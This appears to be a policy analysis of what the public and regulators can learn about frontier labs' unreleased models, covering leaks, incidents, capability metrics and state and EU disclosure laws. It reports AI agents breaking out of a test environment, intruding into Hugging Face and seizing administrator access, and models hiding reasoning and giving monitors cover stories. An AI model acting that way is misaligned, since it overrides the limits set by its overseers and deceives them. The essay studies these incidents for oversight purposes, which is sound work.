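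Even after the announcement, which came with a long system card and a plotted index score, outsiders could not tell why Mythos was so much better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. External reviewers got more information, but everyone else had only guesses, such as Ryan Greenblatt's that training had taken around 10²⁷ operations. Knowing the cause would have helped them judge whether Mythos was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress.

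### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The next day, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI later published a technical report from which most of the dates can be reconstructed. On 26 June, an agent running on an unreleased research model helped take control of a piece of OpenAI's internal software during a cybersecurity test. Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

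OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the event quickly, one day after discovering it. But the event forced this disclosure, because Hugging Face already held half of the evidence and OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet for long.

OpenAI changed its description of the model within a week. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had also taken part in the attack. This wording suggested that the model would soon be on sale. In an update on 28 July, the company called it an internal-only research prototype that was "never intended for public release". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted that update with the much fuller account from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

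The technical report, published by late August, gave more details about the prototype. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. The investigation into the prototype also revealed a second internal-only model, which had obtained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI did not intend to release it either.

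Without the intrusion, the public might never have learned much about the prototype. A company needs no system card for a model it doesn't plan to sell, and a model with few users has few people who could leak it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that OpenAI had seen trouble earlier without telling the public. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and decided that the test could continue. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* observes that federal regulation is so light that AI companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

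On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI wrote publicly about an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treated this as a separate incident, but Fortune (2026) identified the model as the one involved in the intrusion. If Fortune was right, OpenAI had already chosen to mention the prototype, though not by name, and the intrusion mainly forced it to disclose how dangerous the model could be.

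### What insiders told Axios

Companies announce results and sometimes have to admit to incidents. Staff can also report what people inside think about the models, which no company would put in a system card. The sources in the Axios report of 24 November told Mills that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that internal models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether.

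In their replies, the companies did not dispute the main point. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the release of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to be invented or to rest on one employee's exaggeration. But there may be less independent evidence than that number suggests. Mills describes the sources as familiar with internal debates, which could include people who had heard about the strongest models without using them, and many may have been repeating the same conversations. Frightened employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article is better evidence that the fear exists than of how common it is.

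The sources gave no scores, model names or dates that readers could use to calculate a delay. "Far more powerful" could describe a lead of about two months, like the one Brinton's figure implies for Anthropic, or a much larger one. Staff impressions of a company's progress can also be inaccurate, as Anthropic's October speed-up polls showed.

Leaks of this kind are most likely when many people know a secret and are troubled by it. They are much less likely to come from a team of three working on olympiad problems, or from a prototype's handful of users, than from thousands of engineers who use a model every day. A model used that widely is also the kind most likely to be speeding up a company's research, so leaks should give some warning of a large advance that a company has put to work, but little idea of its size.

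### Cases that never surfaced

The table includes only models that became known, so it cannot show how many did not, and its delays are not a reliable guide to the typical delay. Suppose that half of all internal models become known after one month and the other half after two years. Someone who looks at models finished in the past year will have heard of nearly all of the first group and none of the second, and will conclude that the average delay is one month when it is actually 12.5 months.

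Developers' choices about what to announce bias the sample further. Three of the seven cases are in mathematics, because a proof brings the developer credit and reveals little. Acharya and Delaney, writing in 2025 about AI systems that remain hidden inside companies, used OpenAI's olympiad model as their example, although OpenAI had advertised its abilities. Writers on this subject can hardly avoid the problem, since they can only cite models they have heard of.

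Accidents are more informative, because the company doesn't choose them. Of the two in the table, the misconfigured data store exposed a model that Anthropic was preparing to announce, and the intrusion exposed one that OpenAI never meant to release, and then a second such model. This suggests that unannounced models are fairly common at these companies, as one would expect of firms that train models for research. But the accidents are weak evidence of how capable such models usually are, because a model that can break out of a test environment is more likely to cause an incident than an ordinary one. Incidents will therefore tend to reveal the strongest models or the most poorly contained ones.

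The government may know about some unreleased models that the public does not. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking and electronic spying agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which VandeHei does not name. The account comes from one journalist's conversations, and it is unclear what rejection involved or what power the government used. If it is even roughly correct, the table omits some models that officials thought worth stopping.

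These cases show that developers have repeatedly had models well ahead of anything they sold, and that a secret known to several companies and a government can last for months. They don't establish the most a developer could hide or the longest it could hide it.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Outsiders sometimes try to infer what developers haven't disclosed by asking which results are missing. On 28 November 2026, the mathematical consultant Cook (2026) discussed speculation in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. Cook noted one piece of evidence for this, which was that AI-assisted proofs had recently appeared in many areas of mathematics but conspicuously not in cryptography. Milgrom's sceptical buyer draws a similar inference from a salesman's silence.

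Cook also gave a reason to doubt the rumour. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would confirm what most mathematicians already believed, which would not break any codes. Attacking a cipher requires a new idea, and Cook thought that demanded more creativity.

One week later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The suspicion was at least partly right, but one correct rumour does not make rumours a reliable way to learn about unreleased models. According to another rumour the same week, AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly, but nothing in the companies' statement supported this.

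The companies also disclosed more than they appeared to. OpenAI's ten results in August had included one in lattice cryptography, a basis for new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack in the same field that its unreleased models had found. According to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, carrying it out would take quantum computing on an astronomical scale. The companies were thus publishing cryptographic results that did not yet threaten anyone, while withholding those that affected systems in use.

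The government knew long before the public did. VandeHei reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Even if these talks began in the last days of summer, the progress stayed secret for about ten weeks.

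It came out in pieces:

- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.
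- On Thursday, the Financial Times reported that findings by OpenAI and Anthropic lay behind the warning.
- On Saturday, the two companies confirmed it in a joint statement.

The government's warning determined when the models became known, and according to VandeHei it came sooner than even the companies had expected. The companies voluntarily told the government about the models, and voluntarily made a public statement after newspapers had named them.

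In a joint statement published on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months". The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders cannot calculate the exact delay between discovery and disclosure.

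The public learned that a capability existed, but the companies did not name the affected systems or indicate how much easier an attack had become. The most useful missing number is how much computing power an attack would take. "Not an immediate threat" and "plausibly could if we spent enough" can both be true, but they describe very different situations depending on whether an attack requires a week of one company's chips or more chips than the world has.

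Some independent confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and "valid". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. As with METR's redacted findings, the public received a judgment from someone with better access to the evidence.

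The companies' own plans may be better evidence than anyone's reassurance. They plan to move their systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. They had earlier expected the move to take several years. A hurried migration is expensive, and a company would be unlikely to undertake one over something of no practical importance.

Partial disclosure did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, fell sharply. By Saturday an American official was telling people they did not have to hoard food. A fuller account might have calmed some of this alarm, though it might also have helped an attacker.

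Reports conflict on what the government asked for in return. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that, weeks before the warning, the NSA asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but attributes it to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts could be reconciled if the request came from another part of the government, or if the NSA considers its request milder than a pause. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause and defended their testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives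 defenders time to act.

They cited Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, in support. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Goldwasser thinks researchers should disclose responsibly when a discovery threatens systems in use, since experts need time to assess it and prepare a remedy, and welcomes closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But Goldwasser argues against slowing the research itself, because cryptography is strong as a result of researchers attacking it in the open for decades. Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, so adversaries could still find the same thing if American companies stopped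 looking.

The companies' conduct fits the first half of this argument better than the second. By their own account they told the government promptly, but it is unclear whether both continued the research. Cryptographers outside a small circle still can't examine the findings, though Goldwasser says the field gets its strength from open examination. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, which gave them a reason to keep the circle small. That fear is compatible with Goldwasser's view that others may make the discovery independently, but the risk of theft calls for tighter security, while the risk of rediscovery calls for faster migration.

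Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, but this is some evidence for Goldwasser's view that such knowledge is hard to contain. If a third laboratory can do the same, keeping the methods secret only delays their spread, and by the companies' own schedule, they need that delay to last until the middle of 2027.

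## Capability measures that companies choose and publish themselves

The joint statement on cryptography gave no figures for what the models could do. But Google and OpenAI had each published measurements of their own progress that autumn, and Anthropic did so the day before the statement. Even if the companies reported honestly, outsiders still have to work out how much these figures show about each company's best models.

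### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some components of the research while humans remained involved. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of building a better model, so a tool that makes writing code much faster counts only if better models also arrive sooner.

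Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The 88% figure measures how often people took part, not how long they spent. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours on each change and now spends one because an AI does the rest. The engineer completes four times as many changes, but a human still contributes to every one. The figure is therefore compatible with a large speed-up in coding.

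The index is better evidence because it tracks the models that the research produces. But whether a trend looks steady depends on where it starts. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index, across all developers, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. If Google drew its trend mainly from later models, the trend already included that faster pace. Argon's high score could also be the start of even faster progress. To test Google's explanation, an outsider would need to know how much computing power went into Argon and its predecessors.

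### Whether Kavukcuoglu contradicted the report

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it with the faster release schedule, but did not claim that the process ran without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

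Both accounts can be true, because the report was about whether progress had sped up and Kavukcuoglu was talking about what had caused the progress. For example, if Google's index rises by 10 points a year, human researchers might account for all 10 points one year. The next year, with the easy ideas gone, they might account for only 7, and AI's help for the other 3. AI would then be a major factor in that year's gains even though progress was no faster. The same explanation fits Argon if AI's help is part of the steady trend and extra computing power lifted Argon above that trend.

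The release schedule adds little evidence of how fast the company's best model is improving. The four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release such variants more often without improving its best model any faster.

Still, the two accounts leave very different impressions, and each suited its occasion. A safety report is more reassuring if AI is not accelerating research, while customers and investors may be glad to hear that it is. Google's practice may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. An estimate of how fast Google would have progressed without AI, like the one METR attempted at Anthropic, would show better than either statement whether AI is accelerating Google's research.

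### How perplexity works

Google's index and Anthropic's AECI are company-specific measures, so outsiders cannot use them to compare companies without more information. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a shared measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. Perplexity describes the model after the first stage. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

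perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)],

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one.

Suppose a piece of computer code has four tokens, *return*, *total*, a division sign and *count*, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the division sign a probability of 1/2, the average would fall to 1.04 and the perplexity to 2.8. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

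OpenAI published the average before the last step, which researchers call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower is better.

### OpenAI's case for it

Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction, as measured by perplexity, is a guide to progress in everything built on it. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers also cannot improve the figure by letting the model think for longer, because written-out reasoning does not reduce perplexity (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

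OpenAI wants to use the measure to slow progress where necessary. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

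OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity falls from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 at the next expected stage, a small numerical change for such a large difference in ability.

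METR examined the 13 models that OpenAI had plotted. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old pace, the loss would take roughly three years to fall from 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects new abilities, compared with five or six months at the new pace.

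Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving, contrary to what some people had believed. OpenAI also put an unreleased internal model on the graph, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed to the further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. On this measure, at least, the public could see the gap between internal and public models without waiting for a leak.

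Mowshowitz notes that the loss on the same graph barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Someone who saw only the graph would have wrongly thought that the company had made almost no progress.

The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Suppose a model's negative log probabilities over a passage add up to 20. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 20 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0, but if it cuts it into 16 longer ones, the loss is 1.25, although the model predicts the passage equally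 well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it did not correct for this, some of the flat stretch may be a result of the change. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with the loss curve for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

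Loss takes no account of what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart, equal to about 17 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

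Anthropic also chose the AECI, and its benchmarks probably favour problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most. The table may therefore slightly understate the capability of GPT-4.5, whose strengths could lie elsewhere. But Kaplan's point doesn't depend on the exact scores, since few people would call GPT-4o and o3 equally capable.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game, because a developer can change it by altering the mix of training text or the format of the test. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so a company using a similar test could look more advanced by training on more code of that kind. If it were approaching a limit and wanted to look less advanced, it could leave code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark with 546 kinds of English text and code,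 because a model that predicts one body of text well may not predict another well. A broad collection like theirs would be harder to game, especially if an outside evaluator kept part of it secret.

The remaining objection is that if developers agreed to limit pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. A model trained this way learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica mentions Anthropic's related worry that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

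These are good reasons not to use loss as the only limit, and Pachocki's proposal did mention other measurements, but they are much weaker reasons not to publish loss. Readers need both columns of the table to see that o3's gains came from the later stage of training.

Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text for their results to be directly comparable. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and Anthropic later did the same with its own. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can therefore compare only the shapes of the two curves, which show which company's loss is falling faster but not which company is ahead.

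Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that outsiders cannot get by testing a public model: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last is close to what Charnock and colleagues had asked for. Anthropic also wants embedded evaluators to monitor such figures. This would help because a company has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as research done by AI.

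Anthropic replied twelve days after OpenAI published its figures, and Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. This looks like a small case of unravelling, in which one company's disclosure makes it more awkward for another to stay silent. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and had no inside information, as strongly suspecting that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained such figures. If so, Anthropic decided within a month that it could publish them after all.

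### Seven times faster or twice as fast

We can't conclude that OpenAI has sped up more than Anthropic just because OpenAI's loss is falling seven times as fast as before and Anthropic's AECI score is rising about twice as fast. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody can show that a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.90 is the same improvement as a fall from 0.77 to 0.76. Scores can therefore rank models without showing how far apart they are.

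Loss is just as weakly linked to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI knows that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76 because it saw this happen. Its expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is vaguer, and nobody can tell from the number whether the next advance will be in biology, hacking or designing AI models.

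METR's time horizon is measured in familiar units of time, but equal proportional increases in it can reflect unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon can rise faster between 2 and 30 minutes without the model improving any faster.

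### What developers do not know about their own models

A company that wants to be candid may still not know how capable its model is, partly because its tests may have become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Even a far better model than GPT-4.1 could therefore score at most about three points higher.

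METR ran into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. The best available test therefore could not show whether the model was limited to tasks that take a person most of a workday or could handle ones that take more than a workweek. That is a large difference in what a company could do with the model internally.

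METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, used longer and more open-ended tasks partly to fix this. The resulting horizon was about a working week, some 17 times GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. That is about four doublings in the roughly fifteen months since GPT-5's release, whereas METR (2026) had found one doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. Longer tasks also make it hard again to measure how long humans take, since paying experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and METR had to estimate some of the times.

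In the update's tests of judgement, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a useful evaluation. Newsroom America explains why this matters for AI research. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is unclear or slow to appear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

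Even a very long time horizon would leave some abilities unmeasured. In an earlier note, METR (2026) pointed out that every task in one of its main suites is self-contained, while most human projects lasting months involve working with others. METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the AI and a person, so it could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project. A developer using similar tests on an internal model could not tell either.

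Results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. A 2025 Google DeepMind model card compared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with other companies' models on olympiad mathematics, giving Deep Think one attempt at each problem and the others the best of 32. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. For a user who can recognise the right answer, one success among the 32 is as useful as success on the first attempt. Both 5% and 81% are accurate scores for the same model. The developer may not know the second figure until it runs the extra attempts, and even then it won't know what a thousand would have produced.

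People discover some abilities only after using a model for a long time or training it further. OpenAI could not have predicted from GPT-4o's loss how much stronger o3 would be, since the two models' losses were almost the same. If the version of Claude that failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August was the one that succeeded in November, Anthropic had underestimated its own model for three months. Long use also reveals weaknesses, such as the failures that OpenAI's staff saw in a long-running model after the company's tests had missed them.

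When a developer finishes testing a model, the capabilities it can honestly report are closer to a minimum than to the model's full abilities, because they include only what people have so far managed to get the model to do. A later report, after months of heavy internal use, would be more accurate, but by then the company's staff may well have moved on to a stronger model.

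## What the law can make a developer reveal

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary, and most of the others were accidents or leaks. Governments have also begun to require frontier developers to report on their models. To see how much these laws would reveal about a hidden advance, suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so that three American state laws apply to the company. From 1 February 2027, hundreds of its engineers in San Francisco and New York use the model to design its successor, but the company never offers the model to customers.

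### California

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main public duty is for developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. That duty would not affect this model, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Lending the model to an outside evaluator does not count.

The company would still have to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, including the danger that a model evades the company's oversight. But it describes procedures, so a reader could learn that the company tests models before staff use them widely without learning that it had just tested a remarkably capable one.

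A more useful duty is to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. If it had filed its last summary on 31 January, the state might not learn about the new model until the end of April.

Even then, the summary need not name the model or give its test scores. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover faster AI research, so a company whose model had tripled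 its rate of progress could truthfully report a low catastrophic risk without mentioning the speedup.

The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 expressly lets the state share incident reports and employees' complaints with the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this. OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify only as the fourth kind. Since it began during a cybersecurity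 test, lawyers could argue about whether the exception applied. A very capable model that behaves well would never trigger a report.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's August claim that AI had not yet doubled the company's speed is a useful test of the ban, because it concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy and left out its private doubts. But Anthropic's central estimate was below a doubling, which would be a strong defence. The ban doesn't apply when a company never mentions its staff-only model, because the company has made no statement about it.

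Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the heavier duties. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a company building a model for a federal agency might have to disclose less to California.

### New York and Illinois

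The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53. Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours and submit internal-use summaries every quarter unless the state agrees to a different schedule. Officials may share those summaries with other government bodies. Large developers must also register their names, addresses, owners and contacts every two years, but the registration includes nothing about their models.

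The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It would cover the hypothetical model because of the engineers in the New York office, but a company that kept the same model entirely in San Francisco could avoid it.

New York's law may become more demanding without a new vote, because the office that administers it can consider adding reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, ask how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had originally passed. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million, and each later one $3 million.

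The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar duties to report internal-use risk and incidents, but goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. If Accenture wanted to audit Anthropic, Illinois might have to decide whether their evaluation partnership counts as a financial interest.

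The auditor would probably find the hypothetical model. To check whether the company followed its framework, the auditor would have to ask which models staff were using and whether the company had assessed them first. But the audit is about compliance, so the auditor need not report how capable the model is.

The state would see less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and send it to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. A company could therefore remove the passage about its staff-only model as a trade secret if it described, as far as secrecy allowed, what kind of information it had removed and why.

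Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses that risk. The hypothetical model was trained with at least ten times that many. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never reaches a customer, because its rules for models refer to placing them on the market.

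Kwon and Casper identify a way the Act could apply to models that a company uses only internally. A company can put an AI system (a model together with the software around it) into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties. This route would also require a connection to Europe, such as engineers in Dublin who use the model.

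The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that helps a company develop commercial products, but they note that its boundaries are untested.

If the Act applies, Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will. This is the only rule here through which a government would reliably learn of a particular model before the company's staff had used it for long.

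Most large developers follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk. In it, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that its existing models have reached, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. No American state asks for such a forecast.

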